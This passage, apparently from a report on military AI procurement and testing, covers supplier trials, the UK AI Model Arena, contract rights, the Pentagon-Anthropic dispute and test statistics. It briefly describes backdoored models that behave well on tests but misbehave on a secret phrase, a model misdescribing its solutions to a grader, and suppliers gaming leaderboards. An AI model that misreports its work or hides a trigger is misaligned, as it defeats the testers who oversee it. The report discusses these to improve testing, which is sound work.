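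ACE recorded real sensor data and replayed it to four suppliers' products as if it were live, keeping the suppliers apart from one another. A live trial would have been less fair, because one firm might get calm weather and the next fog and twice the traffic. With a recording, every product is tested on the same boats in the same weather, and a supplier can change a setting and try the same hour again. A secure test system also keeps the suppliers away from the operational one. But operators who doubt a track might turn another sensor towards it, and a recording can't show what they would have seen.

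The trial changed what the centre wanted to buy. It had expected to find one finished product, but learned that it would probably need several components built into its existing system, and that cleaning up the sensor data first would make the matching much easier. A conventional competition would have found the best bidder for the original, mistaken requirement. The centre's chief technology officer called the findings a "revelation". ACE was promoting its own service and published no scores for the four products, but it seems unlikely to have invented a result showing that its customer had been about to ask for the wrong thing.

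### The AI Model Arena

In November 2025 the MOD's Defence AI Centre announced the AI Model Arena, a platform for running this kind of comparison routinely. Advai built it, and the government's National Security Strategic Investment Fund is also a partner. The MOD expects to assess up to 100 models at once and pick the most promising for closer examination. A system will still need fuller testing before the forces use it.

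For each military task, Advai works with the future user to design a set of tests. Suppliers then submit trained models through a common software interface, and the platform puts every model through the same tests and shows the scores on a live leaderboard. Fawcett (2025), in *The AI Model Arena*, an article for Advai, explains three of the four categories that the MOD uses. Applied to the vehicle detector, they might work like this:

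| Category | What it covers | Possible test of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | How well the model does the task | Count the vehicles it finds and its false alarms |
| Reliability | Consistent behaviour in normal conditions | Check that it keeps recognising a truck from one frame to the next |
| Robustness | Consistent behaviour in unusual conditions | Add fog, a dirty lens or a poor radio link |
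| Security | Consistent behaviour when somebody attacks it | Cover a truck with a pattern designed to fool the model |

The MOD still has to decide how much weight to give each category. Suppose one detector finds 92 percent of vehicles in ordinary footage but only 45 percent when the enemy uses patterned covers, while another finds 86 and 80 percent. The first scores higher on performance, but the second is surely the better choice for a war. Officials should fix the weights, or a minimum score in each category, before they see any results, so that they can't adjust the weights to make their favourite win.

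The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) aimed to have the Arena running by March 2026, and it was in use by September. The MOD's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* invited suppliers to compete with models that detect military objects for drones operating as a swarm on land. The first stage ran from 16 September to 11 October. Firms that passed would spend the second half of October working with military users on "increasingly representative data". In a third stage, planned for early 2027, the chosen suppliers would keep developing their models with the MOD.

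According to the notice, models would be judged on how they perform as well as on what firms write about them, as Bowne's interviewees wanted. But the MOD does not appear to have published any results from the Arena, including how many models it has tested or whether a winner later did well in the field. Fawcett says that the Arena can evaluate up to 20 times as many models as a traditional pilot in half the time and at lower cost, but Advai, which sells the service, gives no data for this estimate. Software can plausibly score a model faster than a committee can, but this is of little use if the wrong model scores highest.

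### How a fair contest can pick the wrong model

With 100 entrants, the winner may just be lucky. Suppose all 100 detectors find 80 percent of vehicles in the long run and make their mistakes independently of one another. On a test with 200 vehicles, the best score will typically be about 87 percent. The army would think it had found an outstanding product, but on new footage the winner would find only about 80 percent of vehicles. With 2,000 vehicles in the test, the best score would be only about 82 percent. The simplest precaution is to retest the top few models on new images and ignore their first scores.

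A supplier can produce the same effect deliberately. If it submits 20 equally good versions of its detector, the best will score about 85 percent on the 200 vehicles, and the supplier can enter that one in the final ranking. A live leaderboard makes this easy because it shows which version best fits the test, even if the supplier never sees an image. Fawcett acknowledges that developers can train models to do well on known tests, but argues that the Arena avoids the problem by using varied, realistic scenarios. Variety helps, but a supplier that can keep submitting models can tune them to a scenario too. The MOD could limit the number of attempts, show only rough scores, and test each model only once on a final set of images kept for that purpose.

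Data leakage is a related failure, in which test images or near copies of them end up in a model's training data. Drone video makes this likely because two frames taken a second apart are almost identical. If the army randomly splits the frames of one flight between training and testing, the detector is tested on near copies of its training images, which can inflate its score. The army should assign each flight entirely to either training or testing, and preferably do the same with places and seasons. Leakage can also favour an existing supplier that has already worked with the army's footage, so the test images should come from flights whose footage no competitor has had access to.

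The Arena's second stage lets suppliers use the realistic data to improve their models, so the MOD would need another set for the final evaluation. This is expensive when analysts must label every frame by hand.

Test data that do not resemble the real task can eliminate the right model early. If the data become "increasingly representative" as the competition goes on, those in the first stage are presumably less so. For example, detector A might find 92 percent of vehicles in clean first-stage images and detector B 88 percent, while on the army's own muddy footage A finds only 70 percent and B 82 percent. If only A goes forward, nobody will discover that B was better on the real footage. The MOD has good reason to start with easier data, because it can't send secret footage to 100 firms, but it should use such data only to remove clearly weak models and let those with similar scores continue.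 Synthetic images, like those in the contest that Bowne's newcomer won, pose the same risk if they leave out field conditions such as mud.

### A private firm running the government's test

Advai's role makes the Arena possible while the MOD is short of testers. The MOD has funded the firm's work since 2020, including work on printed patterns that can make a drone's software mistake a van for a tree. Few companies are better prepared to test whether a vehicle detector resists such tricks. *Breaking AI to Make it Better*, a case study by DASA, the MOD's innovation funding body, quotes Advai's slogan, "We don't make AI – we break it." If Advai makes no AI, it has less to gain from the result than a tester that sells its own detectors.

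Advai could still have conflicts of interest. It also sells testing and monitoring to commercial customers, and one that had paid Advai to find its model's weaknesses could enter the Arena knowing roughly what the official tests look like. Advai's products include a system that automatically retrains models in the field, so it might profit if the Arena showed that competitors' models needed retraining. There is no evidence that Advai has favoured anyone. But suppliers must hand over their trained models, often their most valuable property, and will do so more readily if they know who Advai's other customers are and which of its staff can open the files.

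The MOD also risks depending on Advai the way DOT&E depended on the Institute for Defense Analyses for access to test data. Fawcett calls the Arena "Advai's" platform, while the MOD describes it as a tool that its Defence AI Centre developed with industry. The contract presumably settles ownership. If the MOD owns the test images, the scoring software and the results, another firm could take over within weeks. The ministry's own staff could also occasionally rerun a few models to check the leaderboard.

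## Writing contracts that let the buyer test

FEMA, the American disaster agency, wanted generative AI to help communities write plans for reducing disaster damage. It would have missed its deadlines with a new contract, so it bought the tool through an existing one, which limited the terms it could add. FEMA officials told GAO that the agency then had no right to make the supplier test the tool after the award (*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, 2026). An army that buys a vehicle detector in a hurry could likewise lose the means to check it.

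### The rights and what each one allows

The most useful thing to secure in the contract is a working copy of the model, including its weights (the parameters set by training). With the weights on its own computers, the army can run secret footage through the detector without showing it to the supplier. It can also repeat a test with only the camera changed. Attacks are easier to try too, because testers can use the weights to calculate which small change to an image most lowers the detector's confidence. If they could see only the output, they would have to search for that change by trial and error.

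Having a copy does not give the army permission to do these things. Commercial software licences often forbid reverse engineering, and some forbid customers from publishing test results. The contract therefore has to let the army and any testers it hires do adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to fool or break the detector. It should also let the army share the results inside government.

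Training-data records list where and when the supplier's images were taken, which cameras were used, and what rules were followed in labelling them. Testers can use these records to spot gaps, such as a lack of snowy scenes, and to check that no test image was also a training image. Testers can often do both without the images themselves, which the supplier may not be free to hand over.

The army needs the supplier's test results, including the failures, and its own independent test set. White House guidance described by GAO likewise tells agencies to run independent evaluations on data that the vendor cannot access and that resemble the data in real use.

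Logs record what went into the detector, what came out, which version was running and how the analyst responded. Without them, nobody can tell afterwards whether the detector missed a truck or the analyst ignored the box the detector drew around it. The army also needs rights over the outputs. FEMA did not secure certain data rights when it bought a second tool, which assessed storm and flood damage from aerial images, so it could not share the results with state and federal partners.

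Finally, the supplier should give notice before it changes the model, its settings or any component, and keep the old version available so that testers can compare the two.

### A delivered model and a supplier's service

How much of this the army can do depends on where the model runs.

| | Copy on the army's computers | Fixed version in a government-controlled cloud | Supplier's own service |
|---|---|---|---|
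| Who can change the model | The army | The supplier, once the army approves the new version | The supplier, perhaps without notice |
| Who sees the test images | The army and its testers | The army, and possibly the cloud provider | The supplier, unless the system prevents it |
| What testers can examine | Weights and outputs | Usually outputs only | Outputs only |
| If the supplier leaves | The model still works but gets no updates | Depends on the licence | The model stops |

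When an army tests a model through the supplier's service, every frame it submits passes through the supplier's computers. The supplier might store those frames and later train on them, even without meaning to cheat, which would gradually ruin the test set. Testing can also be slow: if the service accepts ten frames a second, a million frames take about 28 hours. The supplier may charge for each frame, and it may replace the tested version within days.

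GAO nevertheless concluded that buying AI as a service can often be the better approach. AI needs continuing assessment, and officials who ran some of the most sophisticated systems thought that the quality of the vendor's work affected results more than the algorithm did. Under such a contract, the army can still pay engineers to maintain and retrain the detector for two years and require them to deliver each version. Buying a service becomes a problem when the army never receives the model.

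### Where American terms fall short

GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at the Pentagon, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, and analysed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. It chose the 13 for variety, so they don't show how common any problem is. None of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons on matters such as data rights and testing terms.

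FEMA officials didn't document two concerns about the agency's damage-assessment tool. They had told the supplier that the model struggled to tell different types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. FEMA then kept the supplier for another 12 months, so staff elsewhere in the country could have used the same contract without knowing about either concern. By February 2026 FEMA had retired both this tool and the planning tool.

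The Pentagon's early contracts for Project Maven had no well-defined requirements because officials put speed first, and they found that they could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables. They later held a two-day meeting on data rights with lawyers, programme staff and contracting staff, wrote more specific terms on data ownership, and began adding performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts. They still wanted more training on intellectual property clauses. This experience could help any military buying a vehicle detector, but officials at all the agencies GAO selected said they had been left to work out how to buy AI on their own. The four agencies agreed in April 2026 to start collecting lessons.

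The Pentagon's written rules give limited help. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced an invented AI programme and an ordinary software programme through the planning stage of the Pentagon's special route for software. The rules for that route consistently supported building in modules and cybersecurity, but gave weak direction or none on managing training data, tracing a model's origins, deciding when to retrain and dealing with drift. Supplementary guidance fills some of these gaps, but Lugo and Davis list 20 documents that staff may need to consult. The exercise examined only the rules, and some programme offices may do better in practice, but a small office with a deadline will probably copy its last software contract.

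### What CSIS proposes for Britain

British policy is clearer, but the MOD's standard contract conditions do not yet reflect it. CSIS points out that the lasting access to models and data expected under JSP 936 depends on the supplier's cooperation, so the MOD has no protection if the supplier goes bankrupt, leaves the market or refuses access.

CSIS wants standard clauses for training data, weights, evaluation data, operational data and configuration files, with the MOD's rights over each matched to what the mission needs. Suppliers would also have to disclose the models and components they built on and the countries where the system runs, at signature and after any material change. For example, if a British supplier builds a vehicle detector on an American model, American export controls could limit how the British army uses it. CSIS also wants contracts to set aside money for monitoring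 and retraining. The Defense Innovation Unit's military partners had rarely set aside money for monitoring.

These proposals are sensible but lack detail. CSIS would apply the toughest clauses only to contracts above a threshold, which it doesn't define. The MOD's five risk ratings would be a better basis for that threshold than price. CSIS also doesn't estimate how much more suppliers would charge.

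### Depending on one supplier

The US Army received proposals for AI targeting software for its XM-30 combat vehicle with licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have exceeded $500 million a year across the fleet. The Army told GAO that it had rejected these terms and was looking for cheaper licences. It could refuse because it had not yet built its fleet around the software. A buyer that agrees to a low first-year price, with no right to move to another supplier, may face similar fees later, when it depends on the software and can no longer refuse.

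To prevent this, CSIS recommends escrow, in which a neutral third party holds the weights, training data and configuration files, and releases them if the supplier fails or refuses access. It also recommends naming a successor in advance, setting minimum notice periods, and securing step-in rights, which let the buyer take over the work if the supplier stops doing it. Suppliers would have to provide tools and documentation for moving the model elsewhere.

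Escrow can protect the buyer less than it expects. A deposit from two years ago won't contain the version now deployed, and weights are of little use without the software that prepares the images. Once a year, someone other than the supplier should rebuild the detector from the deposit and check that it gets the same score on the same frames. The army would still need engineers who could maintain the detector.

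### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A contract can also limit what the buyer does with a model. Such limits led to a long dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The main record of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's central AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions. In the Pentagon's AI strategy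 of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formalised the designation under two laws and told its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

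Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the company knew how its models failed. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon could at least partly test the reliability claim, but testing could not settle the surveillance claim because it concerns what a government should be allowed to do.

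The Pentagon held that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the military fights, within the law, and that no supplier should hold a veto. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. That would work poorly in the middle of an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

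This is a good reason to choose another supplier but a weaker one to treat Anthropic as a potential saboteur. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude. Michael himself emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, to say they were "very close" to a deal.

The courts have disagreed, partly because they applied different laws. On 27 August Judge Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and that the law in her case covered covert sabotage, not an open argument over contract terms. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from dealing with Anthropic.

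On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. In Judge Katsas's view, the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

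So the Pentagon can continue removing Claude and keep it out of defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number to predict from.

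### Who sets the limits and who can check them

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued mainly about who should set the limits on Claude's use, and much less about who could check that they were followed. Anthropic could not enforce its terms technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The version for national security users recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both limits, Anthropic would have had to trust it to obey them.

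An "any lawful use" clause leaves the same gap, since somebody still has to check that each use is lawful. Either way, the military needs logs and a reviewer from outside the unit under review. A supplier that insists on limits could ask for a yearly statement from such a reviewer, so the supplier would not need to see secret operations itself.

The Pentagon had to judge whether it could trust the model, and it was in a stronger position to do so than its public statements suggested. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on Pentagon systems. Each new version was a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud companies tested without Anthropic's supervision before approving it. The government first warned that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, then relied on the risk that it might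 deliver a "poisoned" new version.

Tests might miss that kind of sabotage, because a model could behave well on every prompt the testers try and still respond badly to a rare phrase that only its maker knows. But as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed, many defence software suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update. The Pentagon therefore needs the same training records, fixed versions and adversarial tests from suppliers that accept "any lawful use", because agreeing to that clause is no evidence that a supplier's model is safe.

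The Pentagon also weakened its case by having Michael write the risk assessment while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Its rules required the assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence.

Some restrictions are built into the product. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners worked with the government on a fix. A military should know about such restrictions before deployment, so its contract should require the supplier to list them, and its testers should look for any that are unlisted.

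### Clauses for the vehicle detector

The army's contract could include the clauses below. The periods are only examples, and the last column gives a fallback that the army might accept if a good supplier objects to the original clause.

| Subject | Clause | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier delivers every version, with weights, to run on the army's computers | A fixed version in a government-controlled cloud, where the supplier cannot see the footage |
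| Training records | The supplier lists the sources, places, dates, cameras and labelling rules, and any outside models it built on | An independent tester inspects the records in confidence and reports the gaps |
| Testing | The army and its contractors may test at any time, including by attack, and share results within government | The supplier gets 30 days to comment before the army shares results, but cannot block them |
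| Data | The army owns its footage, labels, logs and the detector's outputs | The supplier may train on older footage that the army chooses to release |
| Changes | The supplier gives 30 days' notice and keeps the old version available for 90 days | Shorter notice for urgent security fixes |
| Limits on use | The supplier lists all restrictions in the licence, the software and the model, and both sides settle any exceptions before deployment | An army auditor outside the drone units checks the logs and sends the supplier a yearly statement |
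| Escrow | A third party holds the weights, training data and configuration files and rebuilds the detector once a year | The deposit leaves out images that the supplier has no right to share |
| Exit | The supplier supports the detector for 12 months after either side ends the contract and helps with the move | Six months, if the army already has a working copy |
| Failure | The army may withhold payment for any version that fails the agreed tests | The supplier gets 30 days to fix the fault first |

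Without the last clause, the army could prove that the detector fails over snow and still have to pay for it. The contract should also state the pass marks and operating conditions, so that the two sides don't argue afterwards about what counts as failure. It should also say what prompts a re-test.

### Whether such terms drive suppliers away

A small firm may own little of value besides its model. If the army demands the weights and the right to pass them to a successor, the firm has good reason to sell elsewhere. CSIS is concerned that the MOD's existing terms on suppliers' own intellectual property can already put small firms at a disadvantage. The MOD's ten largest suppliers take 39 percent of its procurement budget, and long contracts favour companies that can afford lawyers to read them. If the army demands everything in the table's middle column, some suppliers will probably leave,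 possibly including the one with the best detector.

The army can test a model without owning it. It needs permission to run, attack and log the detector, but rarely the right to sell copies or build a rival. If the army asked bidders to price escrow and full delivery of the weights separately, it could see what each right costs and drop any that aren't worth the money. Standard clauses would also help small firms, which could have a lawyer review them once and reuse the advice in later bids.

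Anthropic's case suggests that testing may not be suppliers' main objection. The company risked an agreement worth up to $200 million over two limits on use, yet it had accepted that the Pentagon would test every new version without Anthropic's supervision. Anthropic is only one supplier, and a rich one. But a promise of confidentiality also helped the Defense Innovation Unit settle a disagreement with a supplier over bias checks.

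If a supplier rejects even the compromises on testing, the army has to decide how much it would lose by not buying from that firm. The detector may be the best one available, but the army's only evidence would be the supplier's brochure and demonstration.

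## Designing tests and deciding how much evidence is enough

If a contract lets the army withhold payment for a vehicle detector that fails, somebody has to define failure. A requirement such as "The detector must find vehicles reliably in all weather" is too vague, because the army and the supplier could argue for months about whether a product meets it. The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing therefore calls for testers to help while officials are writing the requirements. Each requirement should be testable in principle, and the testers should be able to run the tests needed to check it.

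Suppose the army required that the detector mistake fewer than 1 in 10,000 ambulances for military vehicles. The requirement would be easy to understand, but to show with 95 percent confidence that a product met it, testers would need almost 30,000 sightings of ambulances without one mistake. Few armies could collect that much footage.

### Stating the requirement

The testers begin with the operating conditions. In this invented example, the army will fly one type of drone with one type of camera over open and wooded country, over bare ground and snow, in daylight and at dusk. That makes eight combinations, such as wooded country under snow at dusk. Units may not use the detector at night or in fog without a new test, because those are outside the operating conditions.

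The army also has to decide what counts as finding a vehicle. A lorry may stay in view for ten seconds, or 250 frames of video. The analyst needs only one clear alert in time to act, so a detector that draws a box around the lorry in 240 of those frames may be no more useful than one that does so in 50. The army therefore scores each pass over a vehicle once, and treats the vehicle as found if an alert appears within three seconds.

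The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures may not correspond directly to performance in operations, and recommends revising them as testing proceeds. Revising them is sensible as long as testers try each new measure on new footage. Otherwise, someone could drop a measure because a product they favoured did badly on it.

In the end the army requires the detector to find at least 85 percent of vehicles, raise no more than 20 false alarms per hour of flight, and label fewer than 1 percent of ambulances as military vehicles.

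### Base rates and false alarms

A supplier might quote the detector's accuracy, the share of all its answers that are right. This figure can be almost meaningless when vehicles are rare. Suppose the software cuts ten hours of video into 100,000 small squares, called tiles, and only 100 contain a vehicle. A detector that never raised an alert would be 99.9 percent accurate.

The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing also lists two useful measures, recall and precision. Recall is the share of vehicles that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are real. At the supplier's normal setting, the detector finds 95 percent of the vehicles and wrongly flags 1 percent of the 99,900 empty tiles. It therefore raises 999 false alarms and only 95 correct alerts.

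The testers can make the detector more cautious by raising the confidence score that triggers an alert:

| Setting | Vehicles found | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real | Analyst's time at 20 seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95 of 100 | 999 | 9% | About 6 hours |
| Cautious | 90 of 100 | 100 | 47% | About 1 hour |

The normal setting produces about 100 false alarms an hour, too many to meet the army's requirement. The cautious setting produces 10 and passes, but it misses five more vehicles. A unit looking for a few missile launchers might accept six hours of checking to avoid missing those five, while a unit counting supply trucks probably wouldn't.

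Without collecting 100,000 realistic tiles, testers can measure recall on footage full of vehicles and the false-alarm rate on footage of empty country, then calculate the precision for any mix of the two that the army expects.

### How many trials the army needs

If a detector mistakes exactly 1 percent of ambulances for military vehicles, it has a 99 percent chance of getting each one right. Its chance of getting *n* ambulances right in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The army wants enough trials that such a detector would pass by luck less than 5 percent of the time:

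*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

The testers therefore need the system to handle 299 ambulances without a mistake. This result would apply only to the mix of conditions in the test. To make the same claim separately for each of the eight combinations of conditions, they need 8 × 299 = 2,392 ambulances without a mistake.

Demanding a perfect score has a drawback, because it also rejects good products. A detector that errs on only 1 ambulance in 1,000 is ten times better than the army requires, yet it would make at least one mistake in 299 trials about a quarter of the time. Its chance of a perfect score in all eight conditions is only 9 percent. The army can keep the same confidence and treat good products more fairly by allowing a few mistakes in a longer test:

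| Mistakes allowed | Ambulances needed | Chance that the good detector passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The army must choose a row of the table before testing starts. If it plans for 299 cases, sees one mistake and only then extends the test to 473, a bad product has a second chance to pass by luck.

The 85 percent requirement calls for a different calculation because the army expects the detector to miss some vehicles. Suppose it finds 90 percent of 300 vehicles. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300), or about 3.4 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 86.6 and 93.4 percent, and the detector appears to meet the requirement. Halving the margin would require testing four times as many vehicles.

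That calculation assumes 300 separate events, but the testers may have filmed ten vehicles on each of 30 flights. Vehicles on one flight share the same light, dust and camera settings, so the detector tends to find or miss several together. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the 300 sightings carry about as much information as 81 independent ones. The margin grows to 6.5 points and the range starts at 83.5 percent, so the army can no longer say the detector meets the requirement. Filming more vehicles on the same 30 flights would help only a little. Ninety more flights would bring the margin back to about 3.3 points.

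The number of test conditions can also become unmanageable. Six factors with three settings each, such as three heights and three kinds of weather, make 729 combinations. The Department of Defense's manual mentions combinatorial testing, which selects a small set of combinations so that every pair of settings from different factors occurs at least once. In this example, about 15 combinations are enough. They would catch a detector that fails whenever snow coincides with low sun, but could miss one that fails only when the lens is also dirty.

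### Testing the model, the drone and the analyst

Before any testing, the army sets aside the images that the supplier must not see. According to the manual, this independent set should grow over time and include faulty inputs, such as a frame that is half black. As in trials that compare suppliers, the army should keep part of the set unused until the final assessment.

The testers first run the model alone, then the model with the drone's computer and radio, and finally the whole system with analysts using it. Model tests are cheap, so the army can reject a hopeless product before paying for flights. The order also helps testers find the cause of a problem. Suppose they get these results:

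| Test | Vehicles found out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Model on stored images | 90 |
| Detector on the flying drone | 87 |
| Analyst using the detector | 82 |
| Analyst alone | 74 |

The detector passes the test on its own but fails when analysts use it. Analysts rejected nine of its 87 correct alerts and spotted four of the 13 vehicles it missed. Retraining the model would do little to stop analysts from rejecting correct alerts. The testers should ask them why they did so, and may learn that the box marking the vehicle disappears from the screen too soon.

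The detector alone finds more vehicles than the detector and analyst together, but it would also pass every false alarm on to the commander. If analysts remove most of the false alarms, the team may still serve the mission better. The army should therefore decide in advance how many missed vehicles it would accept to avoid one false report.

A test with people needs to sample enough people as well as enough vehicles. If two analysts each watch 1,000 vehicles, the results show how those two work but reveal little about the other 40 in the unit. A better test would have a dozen analysts each work one shift with the detector and one without, on different footage, with half of them starting with the detector. The manual also calls for measuring usability, response time and workload. An analyst who finds 82 vehicles but is exhausted after an hour won't keep up that performance all night. Even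 a good trial is shorter than a deployment, which is one reason to keep evaluating during operations, as Project Maven did.

### Reaching a verdict

Suppose the army fixes the display and repeats the trial with new analysts and enough separate flights. The evaluators might report these results for three of the eight combinations:

| Conditions | Vehicles found | Likely range | Requirement of 85% |
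|---|---|---|---|
| Open country, bare ground, daylight | 91% | 88 to 94% | Met |
| Open country, snow, daylight | 86% | 82 to 90% | Not shown |
| Wooded country, bare ground, daylight | 70% | 65 to 75% | Not met |

An average of these scores would hide the failure in woodland. The result over snow is harder to judge because the detector scored above 85 percent, but its true performance might be below that. If the army requires the whole range of plausible scores to be above 85, the supplier has to prove that the detector works. If the army accepts any range that includes 85, soldiers bear the risk that the detector does not work, and a small test becomes easier to pass than a large one because it produces a wider range.

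The 95 percent standard is a convention. Under the manual, testers should match the amount of testing to the risk, so an army could accept weaker evidence for a tool that sorts old footage than for one that helps choose targets. When time runs out, approving the system for fewer conditions is usually safer than lowering the standard for all of them. Leaving out snow would halve the number of ambulance trials from 2,392 to 1,196, and the commander would know that nobody had tested in snow.

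### American guidance and its gaps

American programme offices have several documents to guide such tests. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, instructions and manuals set out what the department requires, while guidebooks explain how to do it. The manual on operational testing of AI took effect in December 2024, and the guidebook on developmental testing followed in February 2025. The Department of Defense (2025) added a companion guidebook for autonomous systems that September.

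The AI guidebook also explains when programme offices can ignore most of its guidance. If people wrote all of a system's rules, as in a conventional grammar checker, the department considers the system "just software" and ordinary software tests are enough. A buyer should therefore first ask whether the product learned its behaviour from data, regardless of how it is marketed.

These documents ask for most of the steps in the detector example, but programme offices are generally free to disregard the guidebooks. That is why GAO looked at binding policies in its December 2025 review of weapons testing, which was not specific to AI. It compared them with four practices of leading companies:

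- bringing testers into early decisions about the purchase;
- testing in repeated rounds;
- giving testers the digital models and linked design records that engineers use;
- getting regular feedback from users.

The policies for buying software and for urgent purchases included some of these practices, but the policies for major weapons and the middle-tier fast track, which account for most weapons spending, largely left them out. The army, navy and air force generally added nothing in their own policies, and GAO found the same gaps in the plans of the programmes it selected. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

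A vehicle detector bought as software would thus fall under one of the better policies, though Lugo and Davis found that the rules for that route gave little guidance on training data or drift. The policies may also change soon. In November 2025, months after the Pentagon received GAO's draft, Hegseth ordered the department to modernise test facilities, reduce test oversight and streamline requirements. GAO did not assess the order's effect.

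Even a perfect policy would leave technical problems. The Department of Defense's developmental test office acknowledges on its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that the methods and tools for assessing AI are still emerging.

### Shared tools and the 2026 request for a harness

The manual makes the Pentagon's central AI office responsible for working with the two test offices on common tools for testing AI. The JAIC's test harness was an early example of such a tool.

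In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit and the office that coordinates American intelligence agencies asked companies for a new evaluation harness, under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026), it should test any supplier's AI against the government's criteria. It should work on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on computers with no outside connection, which would avoid the gap that the Marine Corps found in the department's Responsible AI tools. The government also wants it to simulate poor communications, attack models automatically and test new ones as they appear.

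Under the request, experts would also use the harness to compare workload and mission performance for humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The Defense Innovation Unit wants to know whether teams achieve "better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone", as quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026). The analyst in the detector example would fail this standard if the army counted only vehicles found, but might pass if it also counted false reports.

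Separately from the harness, the government asked for benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with rules for scoring them. Benchmarks may be harder to supply, because a company can write software that runs any model without knowing the mission, but only people who know the mission can say what a good answer is. The government asked suppliers to explain how they would work out what counts as a good answer, maintain the benchmarks and stop developers from gaming them. Firms had about two weeks to reply to the request.

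### Testing language models

Language models need different tests because they write open-ended answers. Both the manual and the guidebook mostly leave generative AI for later editions, so American testers have to adapt their methods themselves.

Suppose the army buys a model that reads patrol reports and drafts a daily summary for a commander. Two good summaries of the same reports may have almost no sentences in common. Before seeing any output, officers can list the facts that each summary must contain, such as a newly destroyed bridge, and the errors that would make it unacceptable, such as an invented enemy unit. Graders then check each summary against the list.

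Officers can grade a few hundred summaries, but not thousands after every update. The army might use another language model as a grader, but that grader must be tested too. Suppose it passes 95 percent of good summaries but also 20 percent of bad ones. A model that writes good summaries 90 percent of the time would score 87.5 percent, and one that does so 70 percent of the time would score 72.5 percent. The 20-point gap between the models would appear as 15 points. If officers grade a random sample themselves, testers can estimate the grader's two pass rates and correct the scores. They should repeat this for each model, since the grader may pass one model's summaries more readily because of their style.

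People who check a grader's decisions can also make mistakes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, peralice (2026) describes skimming attempts that a grader had marked as cheating. The model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to be at fault. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions, giving numbers slightly different from those in its code. A human checker should therefore compare the answer with the original material, not just with the model's account of it.

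A language model can also give different answers to the same question. Two models might each answer 90 percent of questions correctly, but one always fails on the same tenth, perhaps those that involve map coordinates, while the other fails at random. A single run would give both the same score, but running each question five times would reveal the difference. The army can forbid the first model to answer questions about coordinates. It can ask the second model each question three times and take the majority answer, which would be right about 97 percent of the time. Repeated runs don't replace new questions, though, because 300 questions asked five times still cover only 300 situations. Richard and colleagues point out a further problem with AI agents, which is that each output becomes the input to the next step.

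### Attacking the model on purpose

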